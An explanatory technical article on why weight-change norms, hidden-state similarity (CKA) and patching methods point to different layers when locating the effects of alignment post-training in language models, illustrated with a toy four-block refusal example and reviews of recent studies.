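# Why weight-change, similarity and patching measures disagree about where alignment sits in a language model

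## What does it mean to ask where alignment sits in a model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Developers first train it on trillions of tokens, a phase called pretraining, which produces a base model that plausibly continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, they train it further on far less data, until it behaves like an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. People often call this second phase alignment training, because it is meant to bring the model's behaviour into line with what its developers and users want.

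A language model is a stack of layers, usually several dozen, that process text in sequence. To find which layers carry the effects of alignment training, researchers can measure how much the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) changed, measure how much the model's internal states changed, or swap parts between the model before and after training and see how its behaviour changes. These methods often identify different layers, partly because the question of where alignment sits has several meanings.

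### Base and tuned checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training. The tuned model is a checkpoint that developers make by post-training the base model, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, such as a mathematical solution that a program can check. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put a 32-billion-parameter model through all three stages. Pretraining took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine, including repeated runs with different settings.

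The Olmo 3 release and the release accompanying the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) both include the checkpoint from every stage, so outsiders can study what each stage did. The answer depends on the behaviour. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a text was written by a human or an AI, and found that most of the change in their answers was complete after SFT. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how easily a hint toward a wrong option sways a model, and found that the final RL stage strengthened the hint's effect in 12 of 13 comparisons with the preceding DPO checkpoint. A claim about where "alignment" sits therefore has to specify the two checkpoints being compared and the behaviour.

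### Blocks and the residual stream

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer is a block with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on each position separately. Each position has a running vector that starts as a numerical code for its token, and every part reads this vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the initial code and everything the blocks have added so far, and an addition stays unless a later block cancels it. The hidden state is the value of the stream after a given block. The model computes its scores for the next token from the hidden state after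 the last block.

What one block adds can therefore take effect several blocks later, without the blocks in between changing it. A difference between two models that arises early will also tend to show up in every later hidden state.

Post-training starts from the base model's weights and normally keeps the architecture, so one can subtract each matrix in the base model from its counterpart in the tuned model. One can also compare the two models' hidden states after the same block when both receive the same text. This would not work for two models trained separately. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate all the matrices that touch the residual stream together without changing a model's behaviour, so the seventh coordinate in one model need not correspond to the seventh in another. A tuned model inherits the base model's coordinates, but post-training could still rotate them.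 Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested for this in five pairs of base and tuned models by fitting the best rotation between the two sets of states on half the prompts and repeating an exchange experiment on the rest. The measured effect was 1.609 logits (raw token scores, before conversion to probabilities) without the rotation and 1.615 with it. Models that Laubrock assembled from the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another also wrote fluent text, which would be surprising if the two checkpoints represented information in incompatible ways.

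### Three questions in one phrase

The phrase "where alignment lives" can stand for any of these:

- Which weights did post-training change?
- Which hidden states differ between the two models on given inputs?
- Which components carry the change in behaviour?

Researchers can address the question about weights with a weight-difference norm, which summarises all the changes in a matrix or block as a single size. They usually compare hidden states with a similarity index such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how alike the two models' states at some depth are over a set of inputs. For behaviour, they usually use patching. They run one model, replace chosen activations (intermediate values its components compute) with the other model's, and measure how much of the difference in behaviour appears.

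The tools also differ in what they need. A weight-difference norm needs only the two sets of weights. A similarity index also needs inputs, and its value can change with them. Patching needs both inputs and a score for the behaviour being studied, so its result is always about that behaviour.

Suppose a language model has four blocks, and the base model explains how to pick a neighbour's lock when asked. Its developers then retrain only block 1, which now adds a mark to the residual stream whenever a request looks harmful. Block 2 does not respond to the mark. Block 3 responds by adding a push toward refusal, which it had already learned to do in pretraining from texts in which people turn down improper requests. The base model did not refuse because its block 1 never added the mark for requests of this kind. Block 4 responds to neither the mark nor the push. The final scoring step responds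 only to the push, so the tuned model refuses.

Suppose the mark has length 1, the push has length 5, and the two are at right angles. The measurements for the lock-picking request are as follows.

| Block | Change in its weights | Distance between the two models' hidden states after it | Share of the refusal that appears when the base model receives this block's tuned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | all |
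| 2 | none | 1 | none |
| 3 | none | about 5 | all |
| 4 | none | about 5 | none |

A researcher who compares weights will locate alignment in block 1, because no other block's weights changed. One who compares hidden states over a mixture of harmless and harmful requests will see a slight difference after blocks 1 and 2 and a large one from block 3 on, and will locate alignment in block 3 or the upper half of the model. Block 3's output changed because its input did, even though its weights stayed the same.

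Patching identifies both block 1 and block 3. If the base model receives the tuned output of block 1, the mark appears, the base model's own block 3 responds to it, and the model refuses. If it receives the tuned output of block 3 instead, that output already contains the push, and the model refuses again. The two shares add up to twice the effect because both patches measure the same chain. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) works through a chain of this kind, in which patching either link alone recovers the full effect and patching both recovers it only once. Asiaee also proves that patching every component whose own computation changed reproduces the tuned model exactly, which here means patching block 1 alone.

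All three researchers are right. The weights changed in block 1, the states differ most after block 3, and the behaviour depends on both. The large difference after block 3 does not mean that training rewrote block 3. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about real models in *Weight Patching*. A component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier in the computation, even though training did not write the capability into its own weights. They found that exchanging weights and exchanging activations picked out largely different components, and they regarded this as expected, not as an inconsistency.

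The experiments of Gupta and colleagues come close to the invented case. They reset the outputs of eight attention heads, the parallel units that make up a block's attention part, to the values these had when the prompt contained no hint. In three models this reversed 69 to 92 percent of the answers that the hint had flipped, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 percent. So the behaviour depends on those heads. Yet when they copied the base model's query and output weights (two of the matrices that define a head) for the important heads into the tuned model, hints changed its answers about as often as before. By contrast, copying the early layers of an SFT model into its base model did make hints change the base model's answers more often. The result for the heads is what one would expect of a component like block 3, but it rules out only that the difference lies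 in those particular matrices, because the copied heads still received their input from the rest of the tuned model.

In real models, post-training rarely leaves any block unchanged. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports that none of the 291 weight tensors (matrices and vectors) in Llama-3.1-8B is identical before and after, although each block as a whole still points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 would mean no change of direction. A weight measure can therefore rank blocks by how much they changed, but it cannot sort them into changed and unchanged. The changes also depend on one another. Zhou replaced the later blocks of base models with those of their tuned versions and measured how much this raised the tuned model's preferred token over the base model's. The gain was 0.76 logits when the later blocks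 received the base model's hidden state and 2.44 when they received the tuned model's, so most of the later blocks' effect depended on changes in earlier blocks.

### Why the answer matters

People ask where alignment sits because they want to do something there, and the answer depends on what they want to do. In the four-block model, restoring the old block 1 cleanly undoes the training. Disabling block 3 would also stop the refusals, but it would damage whatever else the base model used that block for. Someone who wants to monitor the model for harmful requests mainly needs to know that the mark can be read from the hidden state after block 1, before the model computes its answer.

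Choosing which layers to train is less straightforward, because a change that happened in one place could also have happened elsewhere, perhaps with better results. For example, block 3 might have learned to recognise harmful requests without changes to other blocks. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that weights and hidden states changed most in the top layers, but that training only the middle layers gave better results on school mathematics. Asiaee treats the choice of layers to train as a separate question from localization, to be settled by training.

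According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mostly teaches it a format and style in which to respond. A change can be superficial in this sense without being near the output, so its depth in the model is not a reliable test of the hypothesis. In the four-block model, the only change is in the first block, and all it does is switch on a refusal that the base model could already produce.

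Laubrock's study of human and AI authorship found something similar in Apertus, an open model with 32 layers. On summaries of textbook chapters, the base model could partly tell the two kinds of text apart (a sensitivity of 0.43, where zero is chance), but the SFT model could not (−0.04). A hybrid with the first eight layers from the SFT model and the other 24 from the base model also lost the ability, so the early weights were enough to produce the change. The hybrid scored −0.50, worse than either original model, which shows that combining layers has some effects of its own. Yet the hidden states at the words of the text had barely changed, with CKA between 0.97 and 0.999 in Apertus and the two other model families whose developers released a checkpoint for each stage. The hidden states differed clearly at the position where the answer forms. (With 238 texts and some 4,000 dimensions CKA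 comes out too high, so the contrast between positions is better evidence than the values near 1.) In Gemma 3, another family in the study, the states at the text also changed noticeably, with a median CKA of about 0.8. Laubrock concludes that the results largely fit the hypothesis about the representation of the text, but that the change was not confined to the final stages of processing. Short chat messages gave only partial support for an early location, because early layers from the base model removed the effect of fine-tuning but the first eight layers from the SFT model were not enough to produce it.

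## Do the measures really point to different layers?

The measures often do point to different layers. In studies that apply several measures to the same models, weights and hidden states usually change most near the output, while measures tied to behaviour more often point to the middle layers. But only a few studies make this comparison, and part of the disagreement comes from weak or mismatched measurements.

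### Where weights and hidden states change most

Zhao and colleagues compared base models with their SFT versions for Mistral-7B and for four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because most other open models either combine SFT with preference training or have no tuned counterpart, so the effect of SFT is hard to isolate. They ran each pair of models on 1,000 examples from each of seven test sets, which covered subjects including school mathematics, programming and general knowledge. After every block, they averaged each example's hidden states over its tokens and computed CKA between the two models' averages.

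In OLMo2-32B, which has 64 blocks, CKA stayed above 0.98 until about block 56 and then fell to about 0.94. The two models' states were therefore still very similar at the end, and the late drop stands out mainly because the rest of the curve is so flat.

Zhao and colleagues measured weight change with the raw weight-difference norm, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the old and new weights. In OLMo2-13B, this norm was about 0.05 in the early blocks, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last block. Across that model's blocks, weight change and the cosine similarity of the hidden states had a correlation of −0.79, meaning that blocks whose weights changed more tended to have less similar hidden states.

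This correlation is weaker evidence that the two measures agree than it appears. The weight-change norm covers only the four attention matrices in each block, not the MLP. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B the MLP weights changed substantially more, on average, than the attention weights, so the weight curve may omit the larger part of the change. The CKA values compare the released base and SFT models, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured weight changes in models they fine-tuned themselves on a separate dataset. The correlation thus seems to relate the weight changes of one training run to the hidden states produced by another. Any two curves that bend sharply near the output will also correlate strongly over 40 blocks, even if the bends have different causes.

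Still, other studies also find the largest changes in the late layers. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) produced about a thousand tuned models and found that weight change grew towards the output. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on six datasets. CKA between the original and tuned versions dropped most in the last tenth of the network, to between 0.7 and 0.9.

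Li and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning changed the way each attention head distributes its attention over earlier tokens. They took the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between a head's pattern before and after fine-tuning, and averaged it over positions, test inputs and the heads of a layer. By this measure, which layers changed most depended on the model and the task. The divergence was about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B but between 0 and 1 in Llama-2-7B. So the late peak is common, but it does not appear in every measure of internal change.

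### Which layers carry the behaviour

To find out which layers matter for performance, Zhao and colleagues replaced groups of adjacent blocks in the base model with their SFT counterparts, and vice versa. Exchanging early or late blocks hurt performance, while exchanging middle blocks did no harm or helped slightly, a pattern they describe as an inverted U. They base their case for the middle of the network on this result and on their finding about training only the middle layers.

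The effects are tiny. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, replacing the first fifth of OLMo2-13B lowered accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. That gain is 42 more correct answers on the full exam of 14,042 questions. A single accuracy score on the exam has a standard error of about 0.004. The error of the difference between two scores could be smaller, because both models answer the same questions, but Zhao and colleagues give no interval for it. They rely on the trend being similar across datasets and models.

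MMLU is also an unpromising score to use because it mostly tests knowledge from pretraining. SFT changes that knowledge little, so the two models hardly differ and an exchange has little to transfer. Gupta and colleagues tested the tendency to follow a hint toward a wrong answer, on which their checkpoints did differ, and got much larger effects. Exchanging the attention patterns in a band of middle layers transferred about 0.72 of the difference in Tulu and 0.61 in OLMo. Random sets of other layers transferred less than 0.3 in nearly every test. The question sets were small (fewer than 60 questions per model family), but the contrast with the random sets is clear.

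Even here, transfer also worked outside the middle band. In Tulu, a single layer outside the band transferred 0.68 by itself and 0.88 together with the band. The separate shares of the band and the layer add up to far more than their joint share, as in the four-block model.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) studies preference training by comparing Llama-3.2-1B with a version tuned by DPO. It copies activations from the tuned model into the base model one layer at a time, and measures how much more the base model then favours the answers people preferred in a standard set of answer pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Only a narrow range of middle layers had much effect. This measure is closer to alignment in the ordinary sense than an exam score is, but the result comes from only one pair of small models.

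### Scoring importance by edge attribution patching

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of change with causal importance. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B to decide whether a review is positive, answer questions about a passage, and translate from English to French, with two datasets for each kind of task. They then used edge attribution patching (EAP) to estimate which parts of the tuned model each task depends on.

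An edge is a connection through which the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP, reaches the input of a later one. A model has tens of thousands of edges or more, and testing each with its own run would be slow. EAP estimates all the effects from a few passes through the model:

1. Take an input x and make a corrupted copy x′ that lacks the information the task needs. For reviews, Li and colleagues masked the words that gave away the sentiment. For questions they masked the answer in the passage, and for translation the whole English sentence.
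2. Choose a score L. Here it is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the strongest wrong one, summed over the tokens if the answer is longer than one token.
3. Run the model on both inputs. For each edge from a component u to a later component v, work out how much v's input would change if u's contribution came from the corrupted run. Call this difference Δa.
4. Compute the gradient of L with respect to v's input on the clean run, which gives the rate at which the score responds to small changes there.
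5. Multiply the gradient and Δa coordinate by coordinate, add up the products, average over inputs and drop the sign:

S(u→v) = | average over x of ∇L(x) · Δa(x) |

Suppose v's input had only two coordinates, Δa was (0.2, −0.1) and the gradient was (3, 1). The score would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so corrupting this edge should lower the margin of the correct answer by about 0.5 logits. The estimate treats L as linear, which is reasonable for small changes but can fail for large ones, such as masking an entire sentence.

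Li and colleagues checked the estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) with real patches. In each model, they replaced the contributions of the 400 highest-scoring edges with those from the corrupted run. Performance dropped by 79 to 86 percent, compared with 44 to 67 percent for 400 random edges. So EAP does find edges that matter more than average, but the random edges did so much damage that the gap was only 13 to 38 points. The models also kept at least 90 percent of their performance when only the top 400 edges were active.

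To compare importance with change, Li and colleagues added up the scores of the top 400 edges in each layer. The layers with the highest totals were often not the layers whose attention patterns or hidden states had changed most. They call the relation between change and causal relevance weak, but this central result rests on comparing curves. The paper gives correlation coefficients only for the overlap between the components used for different tasks.

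Normalised entropy measures how concentrated each curve is. It is −Σ p log p divided by the logarithm of the number of layers, where p is a layer's share of the total. It equals 1 when the total spreads evenly over all layers and 0 when it falls in a single layer. For the EAP scores it lay between 0.40 and 0.74, consistently lower than for the attention changes. In a 16-layer model, those values correspond to an even spread over three to eight layers. The scores are concentrated, but Li and colleagues' description of them as "highly localised" seems a bit strong.

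The list of components is even broader. The 400 edges involve 80 to 109 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, depending on the dataset. On one question-answering dataset, the list included 19 of the 24 induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. This is close to chance, since a random selection of 109 heads would include about 18.

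### What the importance scores leave out

A high EAP score means that the tuned model uses a component for the task, but not that the component accounts for the difference between the base model and the tuned one. If the base model already used a certain MLP to recognise sentiment, that MLP could still score highest even if fine-tuning left it unchanged. To find which components account for that difference, one would have to compare the two models' scores or exchange activations between the models.

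The way EAP corrupts inputs may explain some of the mismatch between its scores and late-layer change. If fine-tuning teaches a model to reply with a bare answer instead of continuing the passage, the components responsible may behave the same way whether or not the answer in the passage is masked. Δa is then close to zero, and so is their score, however much the behaviour depends on them. Learning the expected form of answer was probably a large part of the training effect in these experiments, since GPT-2 Small's score on one question-answering dataset rose by 535 percent. Much of alignment training also concerns the form of a response, so this problem would matter there too.

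Li and colleagues ran one experiment that links causal importance to weight changes. They had found that fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on a different kind of task, and the harm tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important components. So they froze the shared components, fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task, and tested it on the second. In all nine combinations of model and tasks, the model did better on the second task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement ranged from 2 percent, for Qwen2-0.5B trained on translation and tested on sentiment, to 84 percent, for the same model trained on question answering and tested on translation.

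This suggests that weight changes harm another task when they affect components that task needs, even if other components changed more. However, the paper reports neither a control that freezes an equal number of other components nor how well the partly frozen models learned the first task. Freezing almost any large part of a model limits how much it can change, which alone would protect the second task to some degree.

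None of the three tasks is an alignment task. The study is good evidence that large internal changes can occur in parts of a model that a task doesn't rely on, but it is unclear how far this applies to refusals or honesty.

### Weight change and accuracy across a thousand runs

Harada and colleagues approached the question statistically by fine-tuning 12 base models on ten English datasets, separately and combined. The models had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and were developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese. The team varied the amount of data and used both full fine-tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed). Of 1,070 runs, 1,059 finished. They tested the fine-tuned models on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, knowledge, exams and instruction following, and report mainly on ten of the base models.

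At each relative depth, they correlated the size of the weight change with the overall gain in accuracy across the tuned models. The weight change kept growing towards the output, but its correlation with the accuracy gain peaked about 60 percent of the way through the network. The correlation at that depth held within each base model as well as across them. They conclude that the largest weight changes are not the most consequential.

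A correlation with accuracy is not enough to call a layer's change "consequential." Suppose every run makes the same large change in the last block, and undoing it would stop every model from answering in the right format. The change cannot correlate with accuracy because it hardly varies from run to run. The late layers can therefore be essential even if their correlation with accuracy is low.

The choice of dataset could also produce the middle peak, even if changes to the middle layers don't improve accuracy. General instruction data such as Alpaca and UltraChat raised most scores, while FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered them. If the datasets that raise scores also change the middle layers more, weight change there will predict accuracy whether or not it causes the gains. To settle this, one would have to restore the middle layers of the tuned models to their original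 weights and see whether the gains disappear.

Work by Harada and colleagues gives some independent support for a depth of 60 percent. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how the states vary, using the last token of 9,974 prompts in 110 models. In the lower half of the network, base and tuned models had almost the same intrinsic dimension. The tuned models' dimension was clearly higher from a relative depth of about 0.6 and stayed higher up to the output. Of the ten model families, only Yi1.5-9B did not show the increase.

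However, the correlation with accuracy peaks at 0.6, while the difference in dimension only begins there. That difference persists, so someone who ranked layers by its size could well choose a later one. The same holds for any comparison of hidden states, since early differences tend to persist. Even on a single curve, the models may differ most at a later layer than the one where they first differ.

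### Where the measures agree

Some studies find that the layer that changes most is also one where an intervention works. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) took instruction-tuned models and fine-tuned them on incorrect medical advice. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, then recommended urgent care significantly less often in emergencies, while a control version trained on correct advice showed no significant change. CKA between the original model and the harmful one was lowest at the third-to-last layer, and the CKA values across layers were nearly identical for paraphrased prompts and repeated training runs.

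Patching the original model's hidden states into the harmful model at that layer raised the harmful model's rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points. The reverse patch lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points. Repeating the first patch at the third layer from the input produced no significant recovery.

Patching worked at the layer chosen using the similarity index, but patching a hidden state near the output also transfers the effects of changes in earlier layers. A late patch should therefore work, and a patch at the third layer should fail, wherever between those layers the decisive change arose. Patching neighbouring layers and the middle of the network would be a stricter test of whether the third-to-last layer is special.

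In a second case of agreement, Usama and Chang (2026, *The System Prompt Illusion*) compared the hidden states of 17 instruction-tuned models with and without a system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message. In each model they picked the five layers with the lowest CKA and the five with the highest, and replaced their activations with those from the run without the prompt. Patching the low-CKA layers changed the output more in 16 of the 17 models. The test was lenient, however. The score was the share of output lines that looked like code, on ten coding requests, and a margin of 0.01 was enough to pass.

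Some agreement between similarity and patching is almost guaranteed, because exchanging nearly identical hidden states between two runs can hardly change the model's behaviour. (A high CKA value does not strictly prove that the states are the same, since rotation and uniform rescaling do not affect it, but large rotations are unlikely within a single model.) States can also differ in ways that do not affect behaviour, so a large difference does not guarantee a large patching effect. Comparing the most and least changed layers therefore mainly confirms that patching similar states has little effect. It would be more informative to test whether, among the layers that do differ, larger differences bring larger effects.

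The measures can also agree on the type of component. Sun and colleagues note that the greater change in MLP weights fits their causal experiments, in which they exchanged weights and traced instruction following mainly to small groups of MLP neurons and less to attention. This doesn't show whether the measures agree on depth, but it shows that weight change and causal effect can agree when both concern the weights.

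### Which disagreements could better measurement settle?

Some of the conflicting results are competing measurements of the same thing. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), for example, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations at every depth on ordinary web text, but differed in the later layers on instructions. Only the inputs differed between the two comparisons, and the one using instructions is the relevant one for claims about instruction following.

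How researchers combine token positions also matters. Laubrock exchanged hidden states between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 on a task of telling human from AI writing. Exchanging the states at the words of the text being judged did not transfer the difference between the models at any layer, but exchanging those at the positions after the text transferred it from layer 12 onward. At layer 12, the base model's sensitivity fell from −0.12 to −0.50, the SFT model's own value. Zhao and colleagues found that CKA in the same model family drops mainly in the last layers, but they averaged over all tokens of each input. Such an average can hide a decisive difference at a few positions when hundreds of others barely changed. The two results may well be compatible, and computing CKA separately by position would show whether they are.

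The same goes for a weight norm that omits the MLPs, or a block swap scored on a benchmark that SFT hardly affects. Better choices could change the answer, and researchers should make them before treating the disagreement as a fact about the model.

Other disagreements would remain even if the measurements were perfect. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version specialised in mathematics. Of the 1 percent of channels (single coordinates inside the network) whose activations differed most, only 3.8 to 5.6 percent were also among the 1 percent whose weights had changed most. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 1 percent, so the observed overlap is above chance but still small. Both lists can be right, because activations can change where weights did not, as in the four-block model, and a channel whose weights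 changed a lot may be little used on the inputs tested.

Two other results belong here. Li and colleagues compared how much a layer changed with how much the finished model relies on it, and found a mismatch. Harada and colleagues found a difference between the layers that changed most and the layers whose change predicts accuracy.

The contrast between late change and middle importance in Zhao and colleagues' study is harder to interpret. Hidden-state similarity and the effect of exchanging blocks are different quantities, so they could legitimately point to different layers. But the exchanges had effects of 0.001 to 0.003, so it is unclear whether they pointed to any layer. Better evidence for the middle layers comes from Gupta and colleagues and from *Alignment is Localized*, but their experiments used other models and behaviours. To show convincingly that the measures point to different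 layers, a study would need to compare weight changes, hidden states and the effects of exchanging blocks for one pair of checkpoints, on inputs where the two clearly behave differently.

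## What does the size of a weight change tell us, and what distorts it?

Two weight-difference norms can rank the same matrices differently. All such norms use only the two sets of weights, so they don't account for which inputs a matrix receives or what the rest of the model does with its output.

### Four measures of size

Let W be an m × n matrix in the base model, and let ΔW be the tuned matrix minus W. Researchers mostly choose among four measures of the size of ΔW.

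| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw (Frobenius) norm | ‖ΔW‖_F = √(sum of all ΔWᵢⱼ²) | How far did the whole matrix move? |
| Root mean square per entry | ‖ΔW‖_F / √(mn) | How much did a typical entry change? |
| Relative norm | ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F | How large is the change compared with the matrix itself? |
| Spectral norm | ‖ΔW‖₂ = largest value of ‖ΔW x‖ / ‖x‖ | How much can the output change for an input of length 1? |

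The raw norm of a weight change grows with the number of entries in the matrix. If every entry of an m×n matrix changes by 0.0001, the norm is 0.0001 × √(mn), or 0.41 for a 4096×4096 matrix and 0.77 for a 4096×14336 one. Llama-3.1-8B has matrices of both shapes, the smaller in its attention layers and the larger in its MLPs. The same change per entry gives 2.29 for an embedding matrix (the table of initial token vectors) with 128,000 rows and 4096 columns.

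The raw norm of a weight change grows with the number of entries, which distorts any comparison between attention and MLP weights. If every entry in a block of Llama-3.1-8B changed by 0.0001, the raw norm would be 0.65 for the attention weights and 1.33 for the MLP weights, so the MLP would appear to have changed twice as much. Comparisons with the embeddings, or between models of different widths, have the same problem. Comparisons across depth are safer because the blocks of one model usually have identical shapes. Matrix size therefore doesn't explain the rise towards the output that Zhao et al. and Harada et al. found.

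The relative norm corrects for matrix size, but it is unreliable for parameters that start near zero. Suppose a bias (a constant that a layer adds to its output) has a norm of 0.001 and changes by 0.002. Its relative change is 200 percent, yet the layer's output moves by only 0.002. In LoRA, one of the two added matrices normally starts at zero, so its relative change is undefined. It makes more sense to compare the product of the two added matrices with the frozen matrix they modify.

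Papers also define percentage change differently. *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the weights of base and instruction-tuned models differ by less than 2 percent, and by 1.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. It divides the summed absolute differences by the summed absolute weights of both models combined. Dividing by the base model's weights would roughly double the Llama figure, to about 3.2 percent. Cosine similarity can also make changes sound smaller than they are. If a block's norm stays the same, a cosine of 0.99 between its old and new weights corresponds to a relative change of about 14 percent.

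### Equal norms, unequal effects

Suppose post-training adds exactly 0.0001 to every entry of a 4096×4096 matrix, while a different training run adds or subtracts 0.0001 at random. The raw norm of the change is 0.41 in both cases. The uniform change has rank one and affects only the part of an input that lies along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. For an input of length 1 in that direction, the output changes by 0.41, and for an input at right angles to it, the output doesn't change. With random signs, the output changes by at most about 0.013 for any input of length 1, which is 0.0001 × (√4096 + √4096).

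The spectral norms of these two updates differ by a factor of 32, yet for inputs in random directions, both updates change the output by the same amount on average, about 0.0064. The raw norm reflects this average, while the spectral norm measures the effect in the direction where it is largest. If training teaches a block to add a mark for harmful requests, as in the four-block model, the change could well be concentrated, with a large effect on a few inputs and almost none on the rest.

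The stable rank, (‖ΔW‖_F / ‖ΔW‖₂)², measures how concentrated an update is. It is 1 for the uniform change and about 1,000 for the random one. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) computed it for 42 pairs of checkpoints from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The average over a model's matrices ranged from 6.6 to 382, so two real updates with equal Frobenius norms could differ almost eightfold in spectral norm.

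The choice of norm can change a comparison between training stages. In Olmo 3 7B, SFT moved the weights by about 25 percent of their Frobenius norm, and the later preference and RL training moved them by about 0.2 percent, a ratio of roughly 120. The later update was more concentrated, with a stable rank of 26 compared with 200 for SFT, so the ratio in spectral norm would be only about 45.

Qi and colleagues also tested directly whether removing equal amounts of an update has equal effects. They used the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components. Each component takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and produces an output along one direction. Part of an update changes only the singular values of the base model's matrices. They removed either this part or random parts of the same norm from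 two SFT models, then measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| SFT model | Full update | Without the strength changes | Without a random part of equal norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49.2 | 28.9 | 44.2 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | 60.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

In the smaller model, removing the strength changes did four times as much damage as removing a random part. In the larger model, removing the random part did more damage. The norm of the removed part did not indicate either result.

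### From weights to outputs and scores

Researchers questioned weight distance as a measure of functional change well before they applied it to language models. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, saved copies of small image classifiers as they trained them. For each pair of copies, they compared the distance between the weights with the distance between the functions the networks computed. They defined the distance between functions as √(E‖f(x) − g(x)‖²), the typical difference between two networks' outputs on the same image, and found that they could estimate it to within a few percent from a few hundred images.

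Benjamin and colleagues found that a given weight change altered a network's outputs more early in training than later. Between successive passes through the data, the correlation was even negative for most of training, so passes with larger weight changes tended to alter the outputs less. Total distance from the starting point was a better guide, because the weights and outputs moved away from it together. A comparison with a base model also measures distance from a starting point, so within one training run a larger total update probably does mean a larger change in outputs. But the study compared whole networks, not layers, so it doesn't show that the layer with the largest update contributes most.

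For a single matrix, one can derive what the norm leaves out. When the matrix receives an input x, its output changes by ΔW x. The average squared length of this change is

E‖ΔW x‖² = E[xᵀ ΔWᵀ ΔW x] = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), where Σ = E[x xᵀ].

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Σ is the second-moment matrix, which records how large the inputs typically are in each direction. If the inputs were equally large in every direction, Σ would be a multiple s² of the identity matrix and the expression would reduce to s²‖ΔW‖_F². The raw norm is certain to rank updates by how much they change the output only in that case.

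Real inputs are far more uneven. Suppose an input has two unrelated coordinates, with typical sizes of 10 and 1. A matrix with one row could change by (0.1, 0) or by (0, 0.1). Both changes have a raw norm of 0.1, but the first typically changes the output by 1 and the second by 0.1. Σ also depends on the text, so the same update can have a large effect on the output for chat prompts and a small one for code.

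In the tuned model, the input itself has usually changed as well, from x to x + Δx. The output then changes by

ΔW x + (W + ΔW) Δx.

In the change to a matrix's output, the part ΔW x comes from the matrix's own update, and the rest comes from changes upstream. Block 3 of the four-block model has no update of its own, so tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ) would be zero there, which is the correct result if the aim is to find where training changed the computation.

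A change in output affects behaviour only if something downstream responds to it. Let L be a score for the behaviour, such as the logit of a refusal minus the logit of compliance, and let G be the gradient of L with respect to W. For small updates,

L(W + ΔW) ≈ L(W) + ⟨G, ΔW⟩,

where ⟨G, ΔW⟩ is the sum of Gᵢⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ over all entries. This first-order effect also equals ‖G‖_F ‖ΔW‖_F cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the update. The norm therefore sets only an upper limit on the effect. A 4096×4096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, and the cosine between the gradient and a random update would typically be about 1/4096. Two updates with a norm of 0.41 could thus differ in first-order effect by a factor of about 4,000. An update can also lower the score, which no norm can show. And because G depends on the score, the same update can matter for refusals but not for arithmetic.

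For one token position, ⟨G, ΔW⟩ equals δᵀ ΔW x, where δ is the gradient of the score with respect to the matrix's output. This has the same form as an edge attribution score, except that the output changes because of new weights rather than a corrupted input.

The estimate has two main weaknesses. First, it depends on where one computes the gradient. At the end of training, the gradient of the training objective may be close to zero, so an update that was essential for learning would appear to have no effect. Second, the estimate treats each matrix separately, although Zhou's experiment showed that the effect of later blocks depends heavily on changes in earlier ones.

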